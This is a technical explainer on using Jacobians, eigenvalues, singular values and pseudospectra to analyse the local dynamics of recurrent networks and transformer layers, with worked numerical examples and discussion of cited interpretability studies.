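# Local linearisation of neural networks: what Jacobians and their eigenvalues show about a network's dynamics

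## The state of a network, its update rule and its Jacobian

Local linearisation studies a nonlinear system by replacing it, near a chosen point, with a linear system that behaves almost identically there. In a neural network, the point is one configuration of the network's internal activity. The linear system is described by a matrix, the Jacobian, whose entries are the rates at which each number in the next configuration changes with each number in the present one. The method comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of quantities that change by a rule. In 2013, Sussillo and Barak's *Opening the Black Box* proposed using it to work out how trained recurrent networks do their tasks. Since 2025, several groups have computed similar matrices for large language models.

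### States and update rules

A network's state is the vector of numbers it carries from one step of its computation to the next. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of neural architectures, add a useful condition: the state and the present input must together be enough to determine what follows, so that the earlier history is no longer needed. The update rule is the function that turns the present state and input into the next state. With h for the present state, x for the input and h′ for the next state, it reads

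h′ = F(h, x).

In a recurrent network, the steps are moments in time. The network receives a sequence one item x at a time, such as a word or a sensor reading, and updates its state h after each. *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (Vecoven, Ernst and Drion, 2020) gives the standard form of this update as h′ = g(Wh + Ux). W and U are matrices of learned weights, and g keeps each coordinate within a limited range. A common choice for g is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which keeps every value between −1 and 1. Popular variants such as the gated recurrent unit (GRU) also control how much of the old state is kept, but they too apply one function F at every step.

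A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, works differently. It converts each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector; both add to it. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, write the update as

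xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + cᵢ,

where xᵢ is the vector entering layer i and cᵢ is everything the layer adds: the attention output, plus the output of the MLP acting on the vector with the attention output already in it. The running total is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, think of it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it. To treat a transformer as a dynamical system, researchers take the residual stream as the state and the layers as the steps.

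Not everyone treats layers as time steps. Al Mubasher and Awad class feedforward networks as static, meaning that they map an input to an output and keep no state between evaluations. Where they count transformers among the models with steps, the steps are positions in a text, not layers. A layer is also an unusual kind of time step, because each layer has its own weights and so the update rule changes from one step to the next. Since attention connects the tokens, the complete state consists of all their vectors, though many analyses follow only one.

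### Operating points and the Jacobian

The operating point is the state and input around which the linearisation holds. Any state will do in principle, but the most convenient is a fixed point, a state h* that the update rule leaves unchanged under a constant input x*, so that F(h*, x*) = h*. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) gives a very simple example, the rule h′ = 0.5h + 2. Starting from 0, the state moves to 2, 3 and 3.5 and converges to 4, which the rule leaves unchanged. The fixed point depends on the input, so changing the 2 to a 3 moves it to 6.

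A slow point is a state that the update rule changes by a small but nonzero amount. To find fixed points and slow points in a trained network, researchers minimise the squared length of the change, ‖F(h, x) − h‖², starting from states the network visits while doing its task. If the minimum is zero, the state is a fixed point. Sussillo and Barak think slow points deserve as much attention as fixed points because a trained network seldom needs perfect memory. For a task that lasts thirty seconds, a state that takes an hour to drift away works as well as one that never moves.

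Ordinary transformers have fixed points in this sense only by accident, because each layer is a different function and may change a state that the previous layer left unchanged. Looped transformers can have them because they run the same block of layers repeatedly. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped models on school mathematics problems for up to 128 passes and found that three settled quickly while the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting. In the models that settled, the residual stream still changes from layer to layer, but each layer has its own fixed point, so the stream repeats the same sequence of states on every pass.

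The Jacobian J is the matrix of first derivatives of the next state with respect to the present state, evaluated at the operating point. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of the next state changes when coordinate j of the present state changes and everything else is held fixed. The input Jacobian is the corresponding matrix of derivatives with respect to the input. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta whose residual stream has 4,096 coordinates per token, the Jacobian of one layer for one token has nearly 17 million entries.

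Because a transformer layer adds to its input, its Jacobian is J = I + R, where the identity matrix I passes a change in the input straight through and the residual Jacobian R gives the change in what the layer adds. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed J exactly for every layer of three language models. They took the state of the last token in each of 1,000 text samples and passed it through the layer without the other tokens. A lone token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 whatever its state, and these Jacobians leave out any effect a change might have on where the layer attends. This is a real restriction for a language model, but it comes from their setup. A Jacobian over many tokens also exists, though it is very large.

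### The first-order expansion

The equation behind the method is the first-order Taylor expansion. Call the operating point (h₀, x₀), and hold the input at x₀ for now. Then

F(h, x₀) = F(h₀, x₀) + J(h − h₀) + remainder.

The first term on the right is a constant, the state that the update rule produces from the operating point. The second is the Jacobian times the deviation from the operating point. The remainder contains the terms in the square and higher powers of the deviation, and linearising means dropping it. Halving a small deviation halves the Jacobian term but typically reduces the remainder to about a quarter, so the approximation improves as the deviation shrinks. If the input also varies, the expansion has one more term, the input Jacobian times (x − x₀).

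At a fixed point the constant term equals h₀, and subtracting it from both sides leaves a purely linear rule for the deviation δ = h − h₀:

δ′ ≈ Jδ.

Away from a fixed point, the constant term F(h₀, x₀) − h₀ does not cancel. It is the network's movement in one step from the operating point, and it contributes the same shift to every nearby state. The rule δ′ ≈ Jδ still holds if δ′ is the difference between the next states reached from h and h₀. The Jacobian at a moving point therefore describes whether neighbouring runs of the network move closer together or further apart, not whether the state stays near h₀, which it usually does not.

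Sometimes the constant term has a useful interpretation. *Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence* (2022) expands a recurrent network's update around the all-zero state, giving h′ ≈ g(x) + A(x)h, where x is the current word and h is the previous state. The constant g(x) is the state the network would reach from the all-zero state after reading x. The term A(x)h is the previous state's contribution, transformed by a matrix specific to the word. The approximation requires h to have a small norm because the expansion is around zero.

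Sussillo and Barak consider a linearisation useful when the Jacobian term is larger than both the constant term and the quadratic part of the remainder. They work in continuous time, where F gives the rate of change of the state, so their constant term is the drift and a fixed point has F = 0. At a fixed point the constant term is zero, so any sufficiently small deviation qualifies. At a slow point the valid region is more like a ring, because deviations must be large enough for the Jacobian term to exceed the drift but small enough for it to exceed the quadratic part.

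The paper's example of the slow case is a two-variable system in which two fixed points merge and vanish as a parameter a rises through zero. When a is slightly above zero, no fixed point remains, but the motion is still slow where the pair used to be. Linearising there gives a Jacobian with eigenvalues 0 and −2 (the paper misprints the second as −√2) and a constant drift of −a/2 in each coordinate. Trajectories therefore move quickly onto a line and then slowly along it. Without the small constant term, the linearisation would predict that they stop on the line.

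### A network with one unit

A single unit with a recurrent weight of 1.5 and no input has the update rule h′ = tanh(1.5h). Its fixed points, the solutions of h = tanh(1.5h), are 0, about 0.859 and about −0.859. With one unit, the Jacobian is a single number, the slope of the update rule, which is 1.5(1 − tanh²(1.5h)). The slope is 1.5 at 0, so a small deviation grows by half at each step, and about 0.394 at either outer point, so a small deviation there shrinks by about 60% at each step.

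The table compares the linear prediction with the true next state, for a small and a large deviation at two of the fixed points.

| Fixed point | Slope | Deviation | Linear prediction | True next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | +0.05 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 0 | 1.5 | +0.80 | 1.200 | 0.834 |
| 0.859 | 0.394 | −0.05 | 0.839 | 0.838 |
| 0.859 | 0.394 | −1.00 | 0.464 | −0.209 |

For the small deviations, the prediction is accurate to within about a thousandth. For the large ones, it is qualitatively wrong. One prediction is 1.2, but the unit's output never reaches 1. In the last row, the linear rule predicts that the state will return to 0.859, but the real unit has crossed zero and will end up at −0.859. Small errors also accumulate over repeated steps. Starting from 0.05, the linear rule at zero gives 0.38 after five steps and 2.88 after ten, while the unit reaches 0.35 and then 0.83,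 where it is already levelling off.

At an operating point of 0.5, which is not a fixed point, the unit moves to 0.635 in one step and the slope is 0.895. Because the slope is below 1, nearby states move closer to each other, but they do not settle back to 0.5. For example, a state starting at 0.52 goes to 0.653. The distance between the two states shrinks from 0.020 to 0.018, as the slope predicts, while both states increase by several times that distance.

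The number of fixed points depends on the weight. Vecoven and colleagues show that a unit of this kind has one stable state when the weight is at most 1 and two when it is larger. *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (Dave, Giles and colleagues, 2024) shows that the version with a constant bias, tanh(wh + b), has three fixed points when w is large enough and b lies within a certain range, and that the outer two are stable. A unit with two stable states can store one bit, because when it is pushed to one side it stays there after the push ends. Vecoven and colleagues built recurrent cells around this property and trained networks to recall the first number of a noisy sequence 600 steps long. A network using one version of their cells had a mean squared error of 0.0005. A GRU had an error of 0.99, about the same as guessing.

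### Eigenvalues, eigenvectors and singular values

A single slope can't describe a system with thousands of coordinates, so we use eigenvectors, eigenvalues and singular values instead. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix scales without turning, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A singular value is the factor by which one application of the matrix stretches one of a particular set of perpendicular input directions, regardless of where the result points. Pollock (2020) explains in *Linear Analysis of RNN Dynamics*, a tutorial for neuroscientists, that a state displaced from a fixed point along an eigenvector moves in a straight line towards or away from that point. Eigenvalues can also come in complex pairs, which mean that the state rotates as it grows or shrinks.

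Eigenvalues matter in a recurrent network because the network repeats the same update at every step. Near a fixed point, *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020) approximates the effect of one input on the state n steps later by multiplying the input by the input Jacobian once and then by J n times. Along an eigenvector of J, those n multiplications scale the effect by the eigenvalue to the power n. After twenty steps, an eigenvalue of 0.9 leaves 12% of a deviation and one of 1.1 makes it almost seven times as large, so the eigenvalues show which directions the network amplifies, suppresses or preserves. The argument is weaker for an ordinary transformer, because each layer has a different Jacobian and an eigenvector of one need not be an eigenvector of the next. The effect over many layers therefore depends on the product of all their Jacobians.

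For a single unit, the singular value and the size of the eigenvalue both equal the size of the slope. In more dimensions, the singular values can differ greatly from the sizes of the eigenvalues, and a deviation may grow for a while even though every eigenvalue corresponds to decay.

### Why researchers linearise

A trained update rule contains thousands or billions of learned numbers, and reading its formula explains very little. A matrix is easier to analyse because one can rank its directions by importance, find which inputs excite them, and remove the less important ones to see what is lost. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) calls the linearised description "approximate, but highly interpretable".

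In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) used the input Jacobian to study how a GRU that judges whether a restaurant or shop review is favourable handles "not good". The word "not" moves the state to a place where the input Jacobian is different, so "good" then pushes the verdict in a different direction. To find other words like "not", they measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words in the data changed the input Jacobian. "Never", "very" and "definitely" stood out, as did the less intuitive "two" and "poisoning".

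Each Jacobian approximates the network's dynamics only near its operating point. A network with many fixed points has many Jacobians, and Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, point out that the usual search for fixed points does not determine which Jacobian to use for a state between them. When they ran the standard linear approximation for many steps, errors accumulated and it diverged from the network's actual trajectory, so they compared that method's predictions only one step ahead.

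## Sorting directions by eigenvalue: amplified, suppressed and preserved

Near a fixed point, one Jacobian can describe several steps in a row, and its eigenvalues sort small deviations into those that grow, those that fade and those that last. The derivation is short. Suppose that J is an n × n matrix with n independent eigenvectors r₁, …, rₙ and eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ. Any deviation δ is then a weighted sum of the eigenvectors:

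δ = c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + … + cₙrₙ.

Multiplying by J scales each term by its own eigenvalue. After k steps the deviation is

Jᵏδ = λ₁ᵏc₁r₁ + λ₂ᵏc₂r₂ + … + λₙᵏcₙrₙ.

Each term is a mode, and the modes do not affect one another. A mode grows if the magnitude of its eigenvalue is above 1, shrinks if it is below 1 and keeps its size if it is exactly 1. A negative eigenvalue also reverses the mode's direction at each step, so with an eigenvalue of −0.5, the deviation halves and moves to the opposite side of the fixed point.

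A typical deviation contains some of every mode, and the mode with the largest eigenvalue eventually dominates. Until then, the sum of the modes can behave differently from the dominant mode. *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (2026) notes that eigenvalues bound long-run growth but not transient amplification.

### Complex pairs

A complex pair of eigenvalues, ρ(cos θ ± i sin θ), corresponds to a plane in which the deviation turns by the angle θ at each step while its size changes by the factor ρ. With ρ = 0.95 and θ = 30°, a deviation spirals inwards, completing a turn in twelve steps and shrinking to 54% of its original size in that time. If ρ is above 1 it spirals outwards, and if ρ is exactly 1 it circulates indefinitely. The path is generally an ellipse rather than a circle, because the two vectors that span the plane need not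 be perpendicular or equally long.

Fernando and Guitchounts found that about 98% of the eigenvalues of their layer Jacobians, averaged over text samples, belong to complex pairs. They describe each pair as a spiral and conclude that trained transformers send information through rotating modes at every depth. The percentage is weak evidence for this, because a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so nearly 99% of its eigenvalues are also complex. The angles are more informative than the count, which includes every eigenvalue whose imaginary part exceeds a millionth, even though a pair with a very small θ hardly rotates anything. In an ordinary transformer, a deviation also makes only one partial turn in a layer's plane before the next layer's different Jacobian acts on it.

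### Time constants

An eigenvalue's magnitude is easier to interpret as a length of time. Setting |λ|ᵏ equal to e^(−k/τ) and solving for τ gives the time constant

τ = 1/|ln|λ||,

the number of steps in which a decaying mode falls to 1/e, or about 37%, of its starting size. For a growing mode, τ is the number of steps in which it increases by a factor of e, about 2.7. The table gives the values for three decaying modes, along with what is left after 175 steps.

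| Magnitude of λ | Time constant (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Left after 175 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 6.6 | about 1 part in 100 million |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 69 | 17% |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 693 | 84% |

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* studies networks trained on Yelp reviews with an average length of roughly 175 words. In the network it examines most closely, the slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens and the next two had time constants of about 100, which correspond to eigenvalue magnitudes of about 0.999 and 0.99. Most of the other modes decayed much faster, so only a few could carry information from the first words of a review to the last.

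Whether a direction counts as "preserved" therefore depends on how long the task lasts. With an eigenvalue of 0.99, about 95% of a deviation remains after five steps, but less than 1% remains after five hundred. The time constant τ is also very sensitive to the eigenvalue near 1. Raising the eigenvalue from 0.999 to 0.9995 doubles τ to about 2,000 steps, and raising it further to 1.0005 turns slow decay into slow growth. Small numerical errors can therefore determine whether a mode with an eigenvalue this close to 1 decays at all.

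### Continuous time

Many models in neuroscience, and the networks of Sussillo and Barak, change continuously instead of in steps. Near a fixed point, their deviations δ from it follow dδ/dt = Aδ, where A is the Jacobian of the rate of change. A mode of A with eigenvalue μ changes as e^(μt), so the real part of μ determines whether the mode grows, shrinks or keeps its size.

| Direction | In steps: magnitude of λ | In continuous time: real part of μ |
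|---|---|---|
| Amplified | above 1 | above 0 |
| Preserved | at or near 1 | at or near 0 |
| Suppressed | below 1 | below 0 |

Between samples taken Δt apart, a mode of the continuous system with eigenvalue μ changes by the factor λ = e^(μΔt). The real part of μ sets the magnitude of λ, and the imaginary part sets the angle of rotation. A zero real part gives a magnitude of 1, so the continuous and discrete rules for preserved modes agree. However, λ does not uniquely determine the imaginary part of μ, because a rotation of 30° between samples gives the same λ as a rotation of 390°.

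In continuous time, the time constant is 1 divided by the size of the eigenvalue's real part. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Spectrum of non-Hermitian deep-Hebbian neural networks*, study a model in which each unit's activity leaks away over 10 milliseconds unless other units sustain it. The leak subtracts the identity from the Jacobian, which lowers every eigenvalue by 1 and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. To cancel the leak and preserve a pattern, the connections must have an eigenvalue close to 1 for that pattern. If that eigenvalue is 0.99, the total is −0.01 and the pattern lasts about a second, a hundred times as long as one unit's activity would alone.

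Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 200 units to produce a sine wave at whichever of 51 frequencies its input specified. For each frequency, they found a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, with one complex pair of growing modes and 198 decaying modes. The imaginary part of the pair's eigenvalues closely matched the frequency the network had learned to produce.

### Left and right eigenvectors

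The vectors r₁, …, rₙ are right eigenvectors, and they give the patterns that the modes produce. The derivation above also needs the weights c₁, …, cₙ, which depend on a second set of vectors. A left eigenvector ℓ satisfies ℓᵀJ = λℓᵀ, where the superscript T turns a column into a row. Scaled so that ℓₐᵀrₐ = 1, the left eigenvectors give the weights directly:

cₐ = ℓₐᵀδ.

If J is symmetric, the left and right eigenvectors point in the same directions. Otherwise they can differ considerably. For example, the rule that sends a state (a, b) to (a + 0.5b, 0.5b) has eigenvalues 1 and 0.5. For the eigenvalue 1, the right eigenvector is (1, 0) and the left eigenvector is (1, 1). The right eigenvector alone doesn't show how much of a deviation will persist. A deviation of (0, 1), which lies entirely in the second coordinate, moves to (0.5, 0.5), then to (0.75, 0.25), and converges to (1, 0), so the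 network stores all of it in the first coordinate. A deviation of (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the left eigenvector, halves at every step and decays to zero, even though half of its absolute activity starts in the first coordinate.

The same reasoning gives the lasting effect of an input. An input x, measured from its value at the operating point, first changes the state by Jᵢₙx, where Jᵢₙ is the input Jacobian. If one eigenvalue λ₁ is close to 1 and the others are well below it, then after the other modes have faded what remains is

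r₁(ℓ₁ᵀJᵢₙx).

The expression in brackets is a single number, the amount the network retains along the direction r₁. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* calculated this number for 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words. It was close to zero for neutral words and larger in magnitude for positive and negative words, with opposite signs. The networks could therefore process many neutral words without losing the sentiment accumulated so far.

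In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained rats to judge a series of sound pulses by location in some blocks of trials and by pitch in others. Assuming that the brain accumulates evidence along a line of stable states, they show that a pulse's lasting effect is s · i, the dot product of the input i and a "selection vector" s, which serves as the left eigenvector. A relevant pulse can therefore have more effect than an irrelevant one because i changes with the context, because s changes, or both. Rats that performed equally well differed in how much each change contributed.

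It can be hard to tell from recordings whether context changes a network's dynamics or its inputs. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted linear models to activity in monkeys that judged either the colour or the motion of moving dots. A model with context-dependent dynamics and fixed inputs fitted the data about as well as one with fixed dynamics and context-dependent inputs. This ambiguity largely disappears in an artificial network, because one can compute J and Jᵢₙ separately.

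### A saddle and two attractors

Fixed points have names according to their modes. At an attractor every mode decays, so nearby states converge to it. At a repeller every mode grows. A saddle has modes of both kinds. Sussillo and Barak illustrate saddles and attractors with a system of two variables in continuous time:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂

dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂.

Both rates are zero at (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½). The first row of the Jacobian is (−2x₁x₂, 1 − x₁²) and the second is (½, −1).

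At the origin, the Jacobian's rows are (0, 1) and (½, −1). Its eigenvalues solve μ² + μ − ½ = 0, which gives (−1 ± √3)/2, or about 0.366 and −1.366. One is positive and the other negative, so the origin is a saddle. Over one unit of time, the growing mode increases by 44% and the decaying mode shrinks to about 26% of its size. The growing mode's right eigenvector is (1, 0.366), which points roughly towards the attractor at (1, ½) in one direction and the attractor at (−1, −½) in the other.

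The growing mode's left eigenvector, (1, 0.732), determines which of the two attractors a state near the origin will reach. If x₁ + 0.732x₂ is positive, the state ends up at (1, ½), and if it is negative, at (−1, −½). At (0.1, −0.1), the sum is 0.027, so the state goes to the positive attractor. At (0.1, −0.2), the sum is −0.046, so the state goes to the negative one even though x₁ starts positive. The boundary between the two outcomes is straight only near the origin.

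At both of the other fixed points, the rows of the Jacobian are (−1, 0) and (½, −1). The eigenvalue −1 occurs twice, so both points are attracting. But (0, 1) is the only eigenvector, so the expansion in modes from the start of the section does not apply. A deviation of (1, 0) instead becomes e^(−t)(1, t/2). The factor of t delays the decay of the second coordinate but does not prevent it, because the exponential eventually outweighs any power of t. For the same reason, the rule for long-run decay holds even when eigenvectors are missing.

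As with the single tanh unit, the linear rule at the saddle predicts endless growth, but the state slows and settles at one of the attractors. The eigenvalues at the origin correctly show which direction the state leaves in and how fast it initially moves, but finding where it settles requires the other fixed points.

### Layers with a skip connection

Because a transformer layer has J = I + R, J and R share their eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue of J is the corresponding eigenvalue of R plus 1. The boundaries between amplified, suppressed and preserved directions are therefore lower by 1 when expressed in eigenvalues of R.

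| Eigenvalue of R | Eigenvalue of J | Effect on a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | grows by half |
| 0 | 1 | preserved |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | halves |
| −1 | 0 | erased |
| −1.5 | −0.5 | halves and changes sign |
| −2 | −1 | keeps its size and changes sign |
| −2.5 | −1.5 | grows by half and changes sign |

In the last row, the eigenvalue of R is below −2. A negative eigenvalue means that the layer counteracts the deviation, but below −2 it overcorrects so strongly that the deviation reverses sign and grows.

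*Deep Delta Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a layer in which one number, the gate β, controls this. The layer computes a unit vector k and replaces part of the state's component along k with a target value. With k, the target and β held fixed, R has eigenvalue −β along k and 0 in perpendicular directions. The old component is unchanged at β = 0, disappears at β = 1 and would be reflected at β = 2. The design keeps β between 0 and 2, so the layer cannot reach the overcorrecting range. In the running network, k, β and the target depend on the state, which adds terms to the true Jacobian.

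Papers differ in which matrix they report. Fernando and Guitchounts count a mode of J as expanding when its eigenvalue exceeds 1 in magnitude. Patrawala and colleagues use the letter J for the matrix called R above, and classify a direction as reinforced if its eigenvalue is positive, untouched if it is near zero and corrected if it is negative. They call an eigenvalue of −1 a "full reversal", meaning that the layer cancels the deviation completely, not that it flips its sign.

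Patrawala and colleagues also average R with its transpose before computing eigenvalues. This makes all the eigenvalues real and the eigenvectors perpendicular, but it discards rotation. Suppose R turns every deviation in a plane by 90° without changing its length. The average of R and its transpose is then zero, so the plane counts as untouched. But the layer adds a perpendicular vector of the same length to each deviation, and the eigenvalues of J are 1 ± i, with magnitude √2. The classification therefore captures only the part of a layer's response that lies along the deviation.

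The continuous-time rule that a mode is stable if its eigenvalue has a negative real part can fail for layers. Haber and Ruthotto (2017), in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, interpret a layer with a skip connection as one step of a standard method for approximating a continuous system, in which the next state is the present state plus Δt times the rate of change. Each layer then multiplies a mode with continuous eigenvalue μ by 1 + μΔt, and stability requires that this factor be no larger than 1 in magnitude. Even when μ has a negative real part, a large Δt can overshoot and push the magnitude above 1.

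Haber and Ruthotto compared three networks, each with ten identical layers, two coordinates and Δt = 0.1. States moved apart when both eigenvalues were 2, converged on the origin when both were −2, and rotated when they were ±i. Haber and Ruthotto describe the distances between the rotating states as preserved, but this is only approximately true. Each layer's factor of 1 ± 0.1i has magnitude 1.005, so near the origin the ten layers together enlarge a deviation by about 5%. If Δt were 1, as it is in effect for an ordinary transformer layer, each layer would enlarge the deviation by 41% and ten layers would enlarge it by a factor of 32, as long as the linear approximation held.

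Because of the skip connection, an eigenvalue near 1 in a transformer layer may only mean that the layer does little in that direction. A layer that adds nothing has R = 0 and preserves every direction. A simple recurrent network needs suitable weights to have an eigenvalue near 1, since with all its weights at zero it has J = 0 and loses all information about its previous state in one step.

### Relevance to the task

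An eigenvalue measures how much of a deviation survives, and a direction can survive without mattering to the task. Suppose the network's output is wᵀh, a weighted sum of the coordinates of the state h. A deviation δ changes the output k steps later by the sum over all modes of

λₐᵏ(wᵀrₐ)(ℓₐᵀδ).

A mode's effect on the output depends on its eigenvalue, on how strongly inputs excite it, and on how much the output weights overlap with its pattern. It may last for thousands of steps without affecting the output if no input the network encounters excites it or if the output weights are perpendicular to its pattern.

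A growing direction is not necessarily relevant to the network's task either. Sussillo and Barak trained a network to remember three independent bits and found saddles with a single growing direction. The network passed close to these saddles when it switched from one memory to another. They also found two fixed points with four growing directions each. States starting near these two points moved away towards three of the memories, "with no obvious utility", according to the paper.

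Suppressed directions can also be important, because a network has to discard irrelevant input and suppression is one way to do so. But Haber and Ruthotto point out that a deep network that suppresses every direction makes different inputs indistinguishable and becomes very hard to train. To find out what a mode does, researchers have to look at which inputs excite it and how it contributes to the output, or alter it and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

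## When eigenvalues mislead: non-normal Jacobians and singular values

When the same Jacobian acts on a deviation repeatedly, its eigenvalues determine what eventually happens to the deviation, but not how large it becomes in the meantime. For example, the Jacobian J with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.8) has its diagonal entries, 0.9 and 0.8, as eigenvalues, so both modes decay, with half-lives of about seven and three steps. Yet a deviation of (0, 1) grows to more than thirteen times its original length before it decays.

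| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the deviation | 1 | 5.1 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 13.5 | 12.1 | 5.5 | 0.9 |

The growth comes from the eigenvectors. The right eigenvector for 0.9 is (1, 0) and the one for 0.8 is (−50, 1), and these lie along almost the same line, about 1.1° apart. In terms of them, the deviation after k steps is

0.9ᵏ(50, 0) + 0.8ᵏ(−50, 1).

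The original deviation is the sum of two vectors of length 50 that almost cancel. Both shrink at every step, but at different rates, so they stop cancelling and leave a remainder much longer than the original deviation. Scaled as in the previous section, the left eigenvector for 0.9 is (1, 50), so a unit push along the second coordinate excites the slower mode with a weight of 50.

If a matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors and every mode shrinks, a deviation cannot grow temporarily, because its squared length is the sum of the squared lengths of its modes. A matrix with a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors is called normal; symmetric matrices and rotations are examples. For a non-normal matrix, the squared length also contains a cross term for each pair of modes. These terms can start out negative and then fade, which can make the deviation grow. Bondanelli and Ostojic (2018), in *Coding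 with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks*, point out that non-normality is necessary for this kind of growth but not sufficient. The matrix with rows (0, 0.5) and (0, 0) is non-normal, since it has only one eigenvector direction, but it still reduces every deviation to at most half its length.

### Gain in one step

The singular value decomposition describes a single application of J. It finds perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂, … and perpendicular output directions u₁, u₂, … such that

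Jvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ,

where σᵢ is a singular value. For the example, the singular values are 5.14 and 0.14. The input direction that J stretches most is (0.17, 0.98), close to the second axis, and the output is along (0.99, 0.15), close to the first. For a normal matrix, the singular values are simply the magnitudes of the eigenvalues. For any other matrix the two sets differ, although every eigenvalue's magnitude still lies between the smallest and the largest singular value.

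Compounding the largest singular value over several steps can greatly overestimate growth. Six steps at a gain of 5.14 would enlarge a deviation about 18,000 times, but the actual maximum is 13.5 times, because the output of one step points in a direction that the next step hardly stretches. The greatest possible growth over k steps is the largest singular value of Jᵏ, or of the product of the Jacobians if they differ from step to step. They differ in transformers, and *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that training makes individual layers stretch more while the stretching directions of neighbouring layers align less.

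A singular value of 1 means that J preserves the length of a deviation along the corresponding input direction. J also preserves the deviation's direction only if the input and output directions match. A quarter-turn, for example, has two singular values of 1 but moves every deviation to a perpendicular direction.

Singular values depend on the units of the coordinates, while eigenvalues do not. Measuring the second coordinate of the example in units fifty times smaller makes its values fifty times larger, and the matrix then has rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0, 0.8). The eigenvalues are still 0.9 and 0.8, but the largest singular value is now 0.92, so no vector grows. Transient growth therefore depends on how we measure the length of the state, even when the network is the same. It matters for the network's behaviour only if the output, or whatever reads the state next, is sensitive to the enlarged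 coordinates.

### Schur form, Henrici departure and pseudospectra

Eigenvectors that nearly coincide are awkward to use as axes. The Schur form uses perpendicular axes instead. It writes the matrix as J = QTQ*, where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors, Q* is the conjugate transpose of Q, and T is triangular with the eigenvalues on its diagonal. Each column of Q is a pattern of activity, and each nonzero off-diagonal entry of T is a one-way connection from one pattern to another. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* describes these connections as hidden feedforward structure, since a fully recurrent network can contain them even if none of the connections between its units are one-way. In the example, the matrix is already triangular, and the 5 is the connection from the second coordinate to the first.

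Christodoulou, Vogels and Agnes (2022), in *Regimes and mechanisms of transient amplification in abstract and biological neural networks*, build networks from the Schur form because it lets them change the feedforward part while keeping the eigenvalues fixed. Using this form to interpret a trained network needs more care because the form is not unique. Listing the eigenvalues in a different order gives different patterns and different connections between them, so a single entry of T may mean little.

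The total size of the off-diagonal entries does not depend on the ordering, and this is the Henrici departure from normality:

√(sum of squared entries of J − sum of squared eigenvalue magnitudes).

For the example, the departure is √(26.45 − 1.45) = 5. Dividing by √26.45, the overall size of the matrix, gives a relative departure of about 0.97, on a scale from 0 for a normal matrix to 1 for a matrix whose eigenvalues are all zero. The relative departure measures how non-normal a matrix is, but not how much it amplifies. The matrix with rows (0, 0.5) and (0, 0) has a relative departure of 1 and amplifies nothing. Changing the 0.8 in the example to −0.8 leaves the relative departure at 0.97, but the length of the vector starting at (0, 1) then peaks at 5.1 after one step instead of 13.5 after six.

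Pseudospectra give more information about growth. The ε-pseudospectrum of J is the set of all eigenvalues the matrix can have after a change of size at most ε, where size means the largest singular value of the change. For a normal matrix, this set consists of discs of radius ε around the eigenvalues, so moving an eigenvalue from 0.9 to 1 takes a change of size at least 0.1, but in the example, replacing the zero entry with 0.004 is enough. If the ε-pseudospectrum extends a distance d beyond the circle of magnitude 1, some deviation must at some point grow by a factor of at least d/ε. In the example, the pseudospectrum for ε = 0.0164 extends to 1.141, which guarantees growth by a factor of at least about 8.6. The true maximum is 13.5.

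This sensitivity also limits how far one can trust computed eigenvalues. In a chain of 100 units where each unit copies its activity to the next, all the eigenvalues are zero, yet a signal entering at one end travels for 99 steps at full strength. Connecting the last unit back to the first with a weight of 10⁻¹⁰ raises the magnitude of every eigenvalue from 0 to 0.79, but doesn't change the signal's first 99 steps. Even a change of 10⁻¹⁶, about the size of a rounding error, can raise the magnitudes to 0.69. For a matrix like this, a plot of the computed eigenvalues may reflect rounding error more than the network's dynamics.

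### The symmetric part and its blind spot

Any square matrix M is the sum of a symmetric part, S = (M + Mᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (M − Mᵀ)/2. The antisymmetric part always produces a vector perpendicular to the one it acts on. For a push δ of length 1, the component of the response along the push is therefore

δᵀMδ = δᵀSδ.

The eigenvalues of S therefore rank directions from those in which M most reinforces a push to those in which it most opposes it.

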